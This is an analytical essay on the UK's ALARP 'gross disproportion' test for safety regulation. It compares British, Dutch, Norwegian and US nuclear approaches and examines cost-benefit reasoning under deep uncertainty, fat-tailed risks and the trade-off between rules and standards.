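*Tolerable or Acceptable* (Ale, 2005) compares the British and Dutch rules for major accidents and finds that they lead to very similar land use and levels of risk. Ale found this surprising because the two countries' historical, legal and political settings differ so much. He also warned that criteria with the same number do not necessarily mean the same thing. For instance, both countries use one in a million as a boundary, but a Dutch authority must normally keep the risk to housing below it, while a British operator may exceed it a hundredfold if the cost of reducing the risk is high enough.

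The legal traditions help to explain the difference. British judges developed the duty case by case, often after an accident. Dutch law is codified, and a company expects to find its obligations in the text before it builds. The Dutch limit also grew out of planning decisions in a crowded country, where officials had to decide how close to a hazardous site people could live. They needed a boundary they could draw on a map, which "reasonably practicable" does not provide.

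The British and Dutch systems may produce similar outcomes because they approach the same level of risk from opposite directions. British operators start from a loose limit and have to keep improving on it. Dutch operators face a tight limit on risk to individuals, but authorities can be flexible about group risk. British planning also relies on numbers more than the 1974 Act suggests, because HSE advises councils on new housing near hazardous sites using zones that it often bases on individual risk.

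Given Ale's finding, critics should be cautious about assuming that countries with different legal wording have different levels of safety. But he compared only two countries, both rich and experienced in quantified risk analysis, and the Dutch rules have changed since. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* reviewed seven EU countries and found significant differences in their criteria and in how they carry out risk analysis. Regulators could also achieve similar overall results while making inconsistent decisions about individual plants, because strict and lenient decisions can cancel out.

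### Norwegian doubts about acceptance criteria

Norwegian researchers have asked whether companies become less motivated to reduce risk once they have met a limit. Terje Aven and Jan Erik Vinnem argued in 2005 that offshore companies could manage without predefined limits and should use risk analysis to compare options. The Norwegian regulator later commissioned two consultancies to evaluate risk acceptance criteria, and Ersdal, a member of its staff, presented the results in *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria?*

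Ersdal reports that many offshore risk analyses compare a facility with criteria it clearly meets, so analysts spend time on trivial verification when they could be looking for improvements. The criteria generally do not encourage companies to reduce risk further, and a weak criterion is the right choice for a business. In the gas terminal example, an operator that sets its limit at 10 in a million rather than 4 keeps the right to argue about the £6 million. An accident also usually costs society more than it costs the company, so the company's preferred limit will tend to be too high.

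A regulator could remove this incentive by setting the limits itself, as the Netherlands does, but that would not give companies a reason to go below them. ALARP is supposed to give them one, but Ersdal reports that ALARP is hard to make work without regulating the process behind it. Somebody in the company has to want to find good measures. In practice, companies often point to cost-benefit analyses and expected present values, which shifts the emphasis from protection to development.

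Ersdal also bases trust in risk estimates on the strength of the knowledge behind them. Knowledge is strong if different teams, free to choose their methods and data, get the same result. It is of medium strength if they agree only when told which methods and data to use. Where it is weak, as with prototypes and unproven technology, the analysis can help people understand a risk and compare options but cannot show that a limit has been met. Ersdal then recommends qualitative analysis and an emphasis on robust designs. A Dutch-style limit is thus only as determinate as the risk estimate, and prescribing a calculation method can lead assessors to agree on a wrong estimate.

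### Whether Britain is an outlier

Some countries besides the UK use gross disproportion. Fingleton, citing the ICRP's preference for "proportionate" decisions, states that other countries do not use it and that the UK is an outlier, but this is wrong as a general claim. Under Australia's model work safety law, the test is whether the cost of a measure is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and New Zealand has a similar provision. Norway's "significantly disproportionate" also requires more than a bare excess of cost over benefit.

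The claim may be fairer if it refers only to nuclear regulation, which was Fingleton's subject. Even there, regulators that use the same word may not apply the same standard. Stephens and Round (2017), in *Integrating ALARP and Inherent Safety into Fast-Track Design*, note that countries with different legal systems and cultures may interpret "reasonably practicable" differently, and the same is true of "proportionate".

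Britain has also faced the opposite criticism. The European Commission took it to the European Court of Justice, arguing that "so far as is reasonably practicable" let employers escape their duties under EU law too easily. The court dismissed the case in 2007. The Commission thought Britain unusual for letting employers plead cost at all, whereas Fingleton thinks it unusual for making that plea too difficult. Neither comparison shows which standard is better. Removing "gross", as Recommendation 8 proposes, could move Britain closer to some countries and further from others.

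### The American proposal to drop ALARA

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in July 2026 to remove ALARA, the American counterpart of ALARP, from its regulations. President Trump had ordered it in May 2025 to reconsider the principle and consider fixed radiation limits. The NRC's reasons resemble the British complaints about ALARP: licensees cannot tell when they have reduced doses enough, and inspectors can enforce the rule selectively. Companies also vary widely in how much they will spend to avoid the same dose, and generally spend far more than the NRC's own benchmark.

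As recently as 2021, the NRC rejected petitions to abandon ALARA, explaining that licensees had to take reasonable measures and did not have to reach the lowest possible dose. It still interprets the principle that way, but now says people in the industry have come to expect licensees to use any available means of reducing a dose, reasonable or not. This is the ratchet that Fingleton describes, but the United States never required gross disproportion. Deleting "gross" from the British test may therefore not stop the ratchet.

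The NRC decided that the science did not support relying on dose limits alone, because scientists have not established a dose below which radiation does not cause cancer. It cites an analysis which concluded that any such threshold would be no higher than 1 rem (10 mSv), while the limit for workers is 5 rem a year. The NRC therefore proposes a "graded approach", in which licensees must take more precautions as doses pass fixed levels. The American Institute of Physics gives the example of radiation training for workers who are likely to receive more than 0.1 rem a year.

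These precautions are meant to keep doses within the limit, and they are no substitute for the duty to go lower where that is reasonable. Suppose a worker receives 4 rem a year and a cheap shield would halve the dose. Under the linear risk model that the NRC is keeping, the shield would also halve the worker's risk of fatal cancer from that exposure. But a licensee that had taken the prescribed precautions would no longer have to ask whether the shield was worth buying. This gap matters more in the United States than in Britain because the American limit for workers is two and a half times as high. If the risk of fatal cancer is 5% per sievert, a yearly dose at the American limit of 5 rem carries a risk of 1 in 400, well above the 1 in 1,000 that HSE treats as intolerable.

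Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists makes a similar objection, warning that doses could rise to the limits without any penalty, for example if employees worked longer shifts (Frazin, 2026, *US moves to eliminate longtime radiation safety principle for nuclear power*). The NRC would also relax a limit on radioactive emissions. It estimates that fatal cancers among 10,000 people exposed to the maximum for 70 years would rise from four to nine. Brumfiel describes another exception, under which some workers could receive 10 rem in a year if they stayed within 25 rem over five years.

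The NRC replies that the main dose limits are not changing and that existing protection programmes would already comply. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the aim was to remove ambiguity and that he expected little change at large existing reactors (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). The NRC estimates that the whole package would save industry about $9.5 million a year. That is small if ALARA has been as expensive as its critics say, though the NRC says it could not quantify every saving. Lyman is right that the legal pressure to reduce doses would weaken, but it is harder to predict how far doses would rise, because companies might keep their present habits.

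The American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT, 2026) reported that the public comment period was due to end on 31 August 2026 and that the NRC had refused requests to extend it. McDermott reported in July that the NRC expected to finish the rule within months and that the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA. As of early December 2026, the NRC does not appear to have published a final rule.

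### Political choices and open terms

Much of the difference between these countries is political. Dutch ministers decided that almost no household should face a risk above 1 in a million from a hazardous site, whatever the cost of preventing it. British governments have allowed cost to be weighed against risks up to a hundred times higher. People can disagree about which policy is better even if both are clear, so a gas terminal passing in one country and failing in another is not evidence that ALARP is indeterminate.

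Indeterminacy arises within each of the three countries, but at different points. British assessors can disagree about what counts as "gross", Norwegian assessors about what counts as "significantly", and Dutch authorities about whether the reasons for accepting a group risk are good enough. *The legal application of the precautionary and ALARA principles* explains that legislators keep using such terms because they lack the expertise to regulate every detail and because technology changes too quickly. They therefore leave part of the rule-making to judges and technicians.

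The Dutch individual limit and the American dose limits avoid the problem because compliance does not depend on whether an operator could reasonably do more. That makes them easier to apply, but they cannot require a £10,000 measure at a plant already just within the limit. A government that wants to require that measure, but not a £10 million measure with the same effect, has to say how much cost is too much. It can publish a number, or use a word like "reasonable" and accept that people will sometimes disagree about what it means.

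## Expected-value reasoning when the probabilities are poorly known

A government that published a disproportion factor would still need a reliable disproportion ratio to compare with it. The ratio uses an expected number of deaths, which depends on the chance of an accident. If engineers' estimate of that chance is off by a factor of ten, as HSE accepts it may be, the ratio will be too.

### Three ratios from one body of evidence

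Suppose an inspector asks how sure the engineers are that the £6 million measure would avert one death. They answer that one is their median estimate, so the true figure is as likely to be above one as below it, and that there is a 5% chance it is above ten. Errors in accident frequencies tend to multiply, so analysts often describe them with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. On a bell curve the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, which gives the spread (σ) and the mean:

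**σ = ln(10) ÷ 1.645 = 1.40**

**Mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2) = e^0.98 = 2.7**

The median gives a ratio of 3, as before. The mean gives 6 ÷ (2.7 × 2), or about 1.1, and the 95th percentile gives 0.3. If the disproportion factor is 2, the operator can refuse the measure when using the median but must install it when using either of the other two figures. An analyst could also get a ratio of about 8 by mistake, by drawing thousands of frequencies from the distribution, calculating the ratio for each and averaging the results. This average is so high because the draws with very few deaths produce very large ratios.

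Expected-value reasoning uses the mean. If many plants had the same evidence and installed the same measure, they would avert an average of 2.7 deaths each. Symmetrical errors do not change this average, but an estimate that may be ten times too low or ten times too high raises it, because the first error adds far more deaths than the second removes.

The mean is still an awkward basis for a decision. There is a 76% chance that the true figure is below it, and 40% of the mean comes from the highest 5% of the frequencies, which engineers usually know least about. The mean is also very sensitive to the spread. If the 95th percentile were 30 times the median instead of ten, the mean would be 8.5 deaths and the ratio would be 0.35.

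A court might not use the mean. On the engineers' figures, there is a 61% chance that the true ratio of cost to benefit is above 2. The operator would therefore win if the judge treated the accident frequency as a fact and asked whether the ratio was more likely than not to be above 2, but would lose if the judge compared the cost with the expected benefit.

### When nobody can supply a distribution

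The engineers in this example know enough to describe their uncertainty precisely. Aven (2016), in *Risk assessment and risk management*, accepts that an analyst can always state a probability, but warns that a single figure may suggest more knowledge than the analyst has. His example is a quantity that lies between 0 and 1 and is most likely to be a half. Many distributions fit that description, and choosing one adds information that nobody has.

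Suppose the engineers know only that the £6 million measure would avert between 0.1 and 10 deaths. The ratio of cost to expected benefit is then between 0.3 and 30. If they also know that one death is the most likely figure, and that other figures become no more likely the further they are from one, the mean must be between 0.55 and 5.5 deaths. The ratio is then between about 0.55 and 5.5.

A measure is undecidable if its interval of possible ratios includes the disproportion factor, so that the evidence allows both verdicts. With a factor of 2, the £6 million measure is undecidable whether or not the engineers know the most likely figure. With a factor of 10, knowing that figure makes it decidable, because the whole interval is then below 10 and the operator must install the measure. Whether a verdict is possible therefore depends on whether the interval includes the factor, not on how wide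 it is.

Experts may also disagree about how to model the accident. One team might use worldwide records of leaks and estimate that the measure would avert 2.5 deaths, while another simulates this particular plant and estimates 0.25. An inspector could average the two estimates, but the result depends on weights that neither model provides. If the factor is 2, equal weights give a ratio of 2.2, and the operator need not adopt the measure. Giving the first model 60% of the weight lowers the ratio to 1.9, and the operator must adopt it.

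| What the assessors have | What the test returns | The £6 million measure |
|---|---|---|
| A known distribution | One ratio, once they agree to use the mean | 1.1 |
| A range and a most likely figure | An interval | 0.55 to 5.5 |
| A range only | A wider interval | 0.3 to 30 |
| Rival models | No agreed answer | 1.2 or 12 |

The last three rows are cases of deep uncertainty, in which experts do not know the probabilities or cannot agree on them.

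The safety engineer Keith Miller thinks the probabilities of nearly all major accidents are poorly known. *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP* (Miller, 2019) distinguishes statistics, which need a large and representative sample, from prediction, which for rare accidents is guesswork. For example, models of major accidents often use data on small leaks, although large leaks have different causes. Miller says the resulting errors are impossible to quantify and almost unlimited in size, and he would leave such probabilities out of ALARP decisions. In his own explosion studies, simulating a few scenarios in physical detail cost about the same as a probabilistic model and led to better ways of reducing the risk.

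Miller's criticism of the data is persuasive, but the proposed remedy goes too far. To show how badly people judge small probabilities, he cites expert evidence in two murder trials that was wrong by nine and ten orders of magnitude. Those errors came from misused statistics about deaths, so they are weak evidence of how wrong a plant model is likely to be. And an operator who has found a good way to contain an explosion still has to decide whether it is worth £6 million. Under Asquith's test, the operator weighs that sum against the risk, which depends partly on how likely an explosion is.

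### Cautious estimates and strength of knowledge

HSE asks for "cautious best estimates" but does not specify how cautious they should be. In the lognormal example, the 75th percentile gives a ratio of 1.2 and the 90th gives 0.5. With a factor of 1, the operator can refuse the measure if the ratio is 1.2 but not if it is 0.5.

Caution also compounds when several people apply it. Suppose the estimate is the product of three independent and equally uncertain inputs: the frequency of leaks, the chance of ignition and the number of people nearby. Three specialists could each reasonably supply a 95th percentile for their input. The product would then be close to the worst case, at 54 times the median and well beyond the 99th percentile of the whole calculation, and the ratio would fall to 0.06.

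Sensitivity analysis has the opposite weakness if the analyst changes one input at a time. Suppose the measure cost £60 million, making the median ratio 30. Moving any one of the three inputs to its 95th percentile reduces the ratio to about 8, so refusing the measure looks safe at a factor of 5. But the 95th percentile of the whole calculation gives a ratio of 3. HSE allows analysts to vary several assumptions together, and says that CBA becomes more suitable for ALARP decisions as its results become more robust. By that standard, CBA is a poor guide when a measure is undecidable.

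Aven proposes giving decision-makers, alongside each probability, a judgment of how strong the knowledge behind it is. The criteria include how well the analysts can justify their assumptions, how much reliable and relevant data they have, whether experts agree, and how well anyone understands the physical process. Suppose two measures both have a ratio of 3, but one is a standard valve with decades of records and the other is a prototype that three engineers have discussed. An inspector who sees only the ratios will treat the two alike. Seeing the judgments as well would give the inspector a reason to be more careful with the prototype.

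A label such as "weak" does not convert into a number of pounds, so it cannot settle how much more careful to be. In a checklist presented to the offshore industry, Aven asks whether analysts have tried to strengthen weak knowledge, and whether they have checked their reasons for dismissing events as too unlikely to matter. In the last step, managers review the analysis and make a judgment. An operator who wants to refuse a measure also has a reason to describe its own knowledge as strong, so an inspector would need to check the label as carefully as the probability.

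Langdalen describes how Aven would build this into ALARP. The operator first looks at the cost and installs the measure if it is cheap. If it isn't, the operator carries out a CBA and installs the measure if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. If the measure fails both tests, the operator goes through a checklist of other considerations, such as whether the measure would make the plant easier to manage or uses the best available technology. The £6 million measure is not cheap, and it narrowly fails the second test even on the mean, so the decision rests on the checklist. The advantage of this procedure is that an operator can never reject a measure because of a shaky calculation alone. But two managers could fill in the checklist identically and still disagree about whether to spend the money.

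### Robust decisions and HSE's precautionary step

Robust decision methods are ways to find an option that performs acceptably across the whole range of possibilities, rather than the one with the best expected result. In one version, minimax regret, an option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best choice in hindsight, and the decision-maker picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

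Suppose again that the measure would avert between 0.1 and 10 deaths, worth between £0.2 million and £20 million. If the operator installs it and the low figure is true, it has wasted £5.8 million. If it refuses and the high figure is true, the loss is £14 million. Under minimax regret, the operator should therefore install the measure, and it needs no probabilities for the values between the two ends. But the choice now depends heavily on the ends of the range, and the top is usually the figure that engineers find hardest to defend. If they lower it to 5 deaths, the regret from refusing falls to £4 million and the choice reverses.

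These methods are more useful for finding options that people have overlooked. Suppose a £1.5 million alarm would prevent 60% of the same deaths. Its largest regret is £3.5 million, less than that of installing the full measure or doing nothing, so the alarm is the best option by this method. British law may not allow this choice, because HSE's rule against cheaper, less protective options applies if the fuller measure is reasonably practicable, and nobody can determine whether it is.

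A regulator can also write a rule that does not depend on probabilities. Langdalen gives the example of Norwegian offshore rigs, which must be able to evacuate everyone by lifeboat even if one lifeboat station is out of use. An operator cannot avoid this requirement by calculating that the extra boats have an expected value of minus 5 million kroner. Such rules are easy to apply, but somebody has to decide which precautions to require, and Langdalen concedes that too much caution can waste resources and hold back innovation.

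For undecidable cases at major-hazard sites, HSE inspectors invoke the precautionary principle if two conditions hold. First, there is good reason, from evidence or a plausible causal hypothesis, to believe that serious harm to many people might occur, even if it is unlikely. Second, the science is so uncertain that nobody can confidently rule out the measure by cost-benefit analysis. In effect, the site has to adopt a measure if the estimated range for its ratio of costs to benefits includes the disproportion factor.

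That settles many cases, and it fits a law that already requires the employer to prove its excuse. It also depends heavily on how "confidently" is interpreted. The table shows the most an operator would have to spend on a measure with the lognormal benefits described above, assuming a factor of 2 and a VPF of £2 million.

| What the inspector uses | Deaths averted | Most the operator must spend |
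|---|---|---|
| The median | 1 | £4m |
| The mean | 2.7 | £10.7m |
| 95% confidence that the cost is disproportionate | 10 | £40m |
| 99% confidence that the cost is disproportionate | 26 | £104m |

HSE does not specify what level of confidence to use. An inspector who wanted 99% confidence could require 26 times as much spending as one who used the median, even if both applied the same factor to the same evidence. The requirement that a measure look reasonable on its face would probably rule out the larger sums, but the decision would then depend on the inspector's judgment again.

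### Whether a large factor already allows for uncertainty

HSE has said that the gross margin partly compensates for imprecise comparisons. In the lognormal example, the mean number of deaths averted is 2.7 times the median, so if engineers report medians, applying a factor of 2.7 is as strict as applying a factor of 1 to the mean. An inspector could therefore defend a factor of about 3 as a correction for skewed errors, with no special bias towards safety.

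The correction for uncertainty should be applied only once. If the engineers have already reported the mean, uncertainty cannot also justify a factor of 3. If they report the 95th percentile and the inspector still applies that factor, the operator's spending limit is 30 times the median benefit and about 11 times the mean. The inspector therefore needs to know which estimate the engineers used before adjusting for uncertainty.

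The disproportion factor is also a poor way to correct for uncertainty because it depends on the level of risk rather than the quality of the evidence. Under HSE's rules of thumb, a worker who faces a high but thoroughly documented risk gets a factor of 10, while neighbours who face an apparently low risk from a new process get 1 or 2, even though the uncertainty may well be greater for the neighbours. A factor of 10 would correctly convert a median risk estimate to a mean if the uncertainty were lognormal and the 95th percentile were about 34 times the median. A regulator who wanted to allow for uncertainty consistently could ask every operator for the mean and keep the factor for other purposes.

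### The chance that the risk model is wrong

Even a carefully calculated mean assumes that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that its own argument holds. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

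Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw alone adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The revised estimate is about a thousand times the original. This kind of correction hardly matters for an ordinary risk of 10%, which might rise to 10.001%.

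A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw in an argument is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the leading ones do, and many flawed papers escape retraction. An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

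The formula can greatly change the ratio of cost to benefit in an ALARP assessment. Suppose a safety case gives a one-in-a-billion chance, over a plant's life, of an explosion that would kill 1,000 people, and preventing it would cost £6 million. The expected benefit is £2, so the ratio is 3 million. With the two one-in-1,000 figures, the ratio falls to about 3,000, and the operator can still refuse the measure. With a 1% chance of a flaw and a 10% chance of an explosion if there is one, the ratio is 3, and whether the operator must take the measure is again open to dispute.

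The main difficulty is that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues acknowledge this in the case of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a black hole. They calculated that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They had no evidence that it was higher, but they doubted that anyone could show it was lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists behind the safety analysis had cited probabilities below 1 in 10^40. The formula gives good reason to distrust such a low estimate but does not provide a better one.

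Finding a flaw in a safety case does not always reveal more danger. An earlier American collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that its safety case relied on the Earth's survival so far, which observers would see even if survival had been very unlikely. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original bound. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is extremely small, almost any alternative is higher, so doubt should normally raise it. They add that independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce this doubt, because they are much less likely to fail together. An operator may therefore gain more from a second team using a different model than from a more precise estimate by the first team.

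Some critics worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that anyone could block any activity by alleging a large enough disaster. It considers the objection irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny. HSE's requirement of evidence or a plausible causal hypothesis also excludes the pencil, but it would not exclude a well-argued scare.

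### Losses with no upper limit

The other problem with very small probabilities is that the expected loss can depend heavily on the largest loss the analyst counts. Suppose an accident has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing at least one person, and the chance of exceeding a given death toll falls to a tenth only when the toll grows a hundredfold (a fat-tailed distribution). An analyst who leaves out tolls above 1,000 expects 0.003 deaths, so a £6 million measure that prevents the accident has a cost-to-benefit ratio of about 1,000. An analyst who includes tolls up to 8 billion expects about nine deaths, and the ratio is 0.3. Without a limit on the toll, the expected number of deaths would be infinite.

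The economist Martin Weitzman (2008) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that ignorance itself produces fat tails. He supposes that future consumption follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, but that people must infer the curve's width from a limited number of observations. Because the curve might be wider than it looks, extreme outcomes are more likely than any single bell curve implies. As disasters get larger, their probability falls slowly while the value of an extra pound to the survivors rises exponentially. The amount society should give up today to secure one more unit of future consumption then has no limit.

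Weitzman calls this the Dismal Theorem. He makes the answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he derives from an equivalent of the VPF for civilisation as a whole. If that figure is 100 times yearly consumption per head and risk aversion is 2, the minimum is about 1% of present consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the minimum is 0.1%. The amount worth giving up still grows without limit as the figure rises, so the analysis depends on a value nobody knows. Cutting off the tail at a convenient point has the same drawback, as the two death tolls above show.

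The economist William Nordhaus objects that the theorem needs extreme assumptions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, works through a simpler version in which consumption itself, and not its logarithm, has the fat tail. Expected utility is finite if:

**2 + k − a > 0**

Here a is risk aversion, and k is a positive number that is smaller when the tail is fatter. The condition fails when a is 3.5 and k is 1, but with the value of 1.5 that Spackman favours for a, it holds however fat the tail. The theorem also requires the loss of utility to become infinite as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however remote the chance of a collision, which no society would do. Nordhaus adds that the theorem does not include policy. If nothing can prevent the worst outcomes, their severity is no reason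 to prefer one measure to another.

These objections to the infinite result are strong, but they do not remove the dependence on the cut-off for very large hazards. Weitzman accepts that the problem disappears where people know with confidence how bad the worst outcome could be. The operator of a chemical plant usually knows this, because engineers can count the people an explosion could kill.

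## The defence that the open terms leave room for judgment

An operator who can count the people an explosion might kill still has to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Defenders of ALARP think that people who know the plant should make this decision, and that Parliament was right not to settle it with a number. HSE treats the open wording as an advantage because it can set goals and let duty-holders choose the methods, which encourages innovation. It admits that the open wording can also make the test hard for both duty-holders and inspectors to apply.

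### What a fixed factor would lose

Suppose Parliament set the disproportion factor at 3 for every risk. The £6 million measure in the earlier example has a ratio of exactly 3, so an operator who wanted to refuse it could add £200,000 to the estimated cost and report a ratio of 3.1. Under the open test, an inspector can disregard such a small change because no particular ratio decides the case. But under either test, companies can adjust their assumptions and an inspector could check the figures.

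A fixed factor would also go out of date, though more slowly than a rule about equipment. A law that prescribed a particular valve would be obsolete once someone made a better one, whereas a ratio changes as costs fall or the value of preventing a fatality rises. But the reason for the factor can become outdated. Evans and Spackman both think the gross margin made up for low valuations of life that economists have since corrected. An open term lets HSE respond to new knowledge without waiting for Parliament, by pressing for stronger controls if a hazard proves worse than people thought and accepting weaker ones if it proves milder.

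The best reason to avoid a single number is that it ignores circumstances. Two measures can have the same ratio of 3 even though one protects neighbours who gain nothing from the plant and the other protects workers who chose the job. But Parliament could write a longer rule that lists such differences, so the defence must also explain why officials should leave these details until a case arises.

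### Rules, standards and good practice

The legal scholar Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains the choice by its costs. Officials fix the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before people act. They fix the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, only afterwards. A rule usually costs more to write, but a standard costs more to apply, because everyone subject to it has to work out what it requires. A rule is therefore cheaper when:

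**Number of decisions × saving per decision > extra cost of writing the rule**

Suppose a rule specifying the right guard for a type of machine costs £2 million to work out and publish. An employer spends £500 to look up the rule, or £5,000 to work out the right guard alone. The rule pays for itself after about 450 employers, and with 20,000 employers it saves a net £88 million. Now suppose a rule on the layout of reactor fuel pools also costs £2 million and saves £900,000 per design. That rule saves money overall only if the country assesses at least three designs.

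Kaplow's analysis therefore supports rules for common hazards and standards for rare ones, which is close to what happens in Britain. The statute contains only a standard, but relevant good practice settles the great majority of cases and works much like a rule. An employer who fits the recognised guard, for example, does not need to know what "gross" means. HSE develops good practice in discussion with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others until they reach a consensus.

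HSE also limits how fast good practice can become stricter. If a few companies voluntarily adopt a higher standard, inspectors should not enforce it on others until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. A company that has exceeded good practice may return to the accepted level.

Fingleton found that the nuclear industry does not work this way. The latest plant design can become the new benchmark, and operators treat inspectors' guidance as mandatory, with some calling it "regulatory" good practice. These habits help drive the ratchet he complains of. Wangmo reports that the ONR's new policy lets inspectors draw on sources ranging from approved codes to international practice. That should make it harder to insist on a single British precedent, as some inspectors did over Hitachi-GE's fuel pool, but it also gives each side more precedents to cite.

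A standard is easy to write only because someone else must decide later what it requires. After an accident with a machine, a court may do so, and other employers can read the judgment. Miller points out that high-hazard sites have very little precedent of this kind because major accidents are rare. Their operators pay to interpret the standard in each case, without a court ruling that would make the next case cheaper. Mistakes at these sites can also do far more damage, which may justify writing a rule even if it covers only a few plants.

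### Miller's reasoned argument

Miller regards most estimates of major-accident risk as guesswork. He thinks an operator can soundly demonstrate ALARP only with a "Well-Reasoned Argument", for which he gives 11 criteria. The operator must identify the foreseeable hazards at every stage of the plant's life, understand their consequences, and eliminate or reduce them where it can. It must show that each barrier works against the accidents it is meant to stop, and that one fault cannot disable several barriers at once. It must also follow good practice and adopt every further measure unless the cost is greatly disproportionate, judged by logic or by society's expectations.

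Miller bases this partly on how courts have handled smaller accidents. The courts have considered foreseeability, good practice and objective evidence, and have seldom relied on probabilities. In *McLean v Remploy* (1994), for example, the court treated a practical joke as unforeseeable. Miller also thinks complex risk models are now inadmissible, citing guides that the Royal Statistical Society published for judges and lawyers. This claim is too strong, because a learned society cannot change the law of evidence, and HSE still accepts cost-benefit analysis (CBA) as part of an ALARP case.

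The method can uncover facts that a calculation would miss. Miller used it to challenge the practice of shutting down offshore gas platforms whenever their fire-fighting systems failed. Risk modellers normally assume that such a system reduces the risk by some fixed amount. Miller found that it could not stop a fire from escalating and would produce large quantities of superheated steam, and that technicians had to fly out by helicopter to maintain it. This is one of four successes he reports from his own work, so it shows what a good analyst can do but not whether two analysts would reach the same answer.

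The word "foreseeable" also brings probability back into the argument, as judgments about likelihood made without numbers. Miller would let an operator disregard the rupture of an unusually large pipe if a disaster would also require an unlikely wind and a failed shutdown system. He cites official guidance that a helicopter hitting an offshore platform is foreseeable but an airliner hitting one is not.

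The method also does not settle close cases. Miller expects truly unreasonable proposals to be obvious to a court, and gives the example of building a nuclear power station deep underground. But he discusses a harder case, the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove, which killed 31 people. An earlier CBA had put the cost of automatic train protection at 3.1 times its benefit, almost the same ratio as in the £6 million example. The public inquiry found the analysis sound. Miller thinks the inquiry should have dismissed the result as inconclusive, because the possible errors were much larger than 3.1. He is probably right about the errors, but the disagreement shows that gross disproportion was not obvious at that ratio. Under his rule for such cases, the operator must install any measure that it cannot show to be grossly disproportionate. This would settle the £6 million case by making the test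 stricter.

### How the nuclear industry is supposed to settle disagreements

The UK government published its *Ways of Working* principles for the nuclear industry in November 2025, and ONR welcomed them the following February in *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026). The principles set out how operators and regulators should behave when they disagree about what is "reasonably practicable", but they do not define the term or impose new requirements.

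At the start of a project, the two sides should identify the good practice that is likely to apply and agree to keep a record of their discussions. They should keep to positions they have already agreed unless circumstances change, for example because of new technology or lessons from plants abroad. If they still disagree, either side can seek a second opinion, where appropriate from a separate part of the organisation. The matter then goes to more senior people, who need the right expertise and should not automatically support their juniors. Statutory appeals exist in some cases, but under the principles they are a last resort because they take so long.

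Suppose an operator and an inspector agree that the ratio is 3 but disagree about whether that is grossly disproportionate. The principles do not make the answer determinate, since a second inspector might put the factor at 2 or at 5. They do lead the parties to a decision, and respect for earlier decisions should then keep it stable for the rest of the project. The dispute also need not stop construction, because the regulator can find that an operator has not fully complied and still allow the project to continue.

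People outside the industry have little part in these judgments. The principles use "stakeholder" to mean operators, regulators, designers and future operators. They advise these parties to seek consensus on when "enough evidence is enough", but do not include workers or neighbours in that discussion. Melchers's worry about criteria negotiated out of public view has some force here. HSE at least consults trade unions about good practice.

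Fingleton proposes a more accountable way to exercise judgment. A Commission for Nuclear Regulation, with five full-time members, would hear regulators, industry and others in public, except where national security prevents it, and make the final decision on major questions. The government has accepted the taskforce's recommendations in principle and promises, in HM Treasury's *Implementing the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce Review* (2026), to carry out the measures in its response by December 2027. But the ONR would still make day-to-day decisions about existing civil plants, and many ALARP disputes are about those decisions.

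### Why operators pay instead of arguing

Fingleton raises the most serious practical objection to leaving the terms open, which is that operators find it cheaper to add controls than to argue. Some newcomers to the UK also fear that arguing would damage their reputation with inspectors. ONR, the regulator, acknowledges in its *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report* (2025) that duty-holders seldom challenge its decisions, although it publishes procedures for doing so. It adds that an independent review it commissioned in 2023 found a tendency towards perfectionism and risk aversion in its culture.

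It is less clear that the open terms are the main reason operators install measures they could contest. Suppose contesting the £6 million measure takes £2 million of staff time and delays the project by a year, which costs another £10 million. With an even chance of winning, the expected cost of arguing is 2 + 10 + (0.5 × 6) = £15 million, so the operator installs the measure. Even if a published factor made victory certain, arguing would still cost £12 million. But if a second opinion took a month and £500,000 of staff time, the expected cost would fall to about £4.3 million (0.5 + 0.8 + 3), and the operator would argue even under the open test.

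In this example, a faster procedure helps more than a clearer definition, unless the definition stops inspectors from raising the point. Fingleton also notes that much of the industry is close to a monopoly and so has little financial reason to cut costs or challenge excessive demands. A company that can pass £6 million on to its customers may not bother to argue, however clear the law is.

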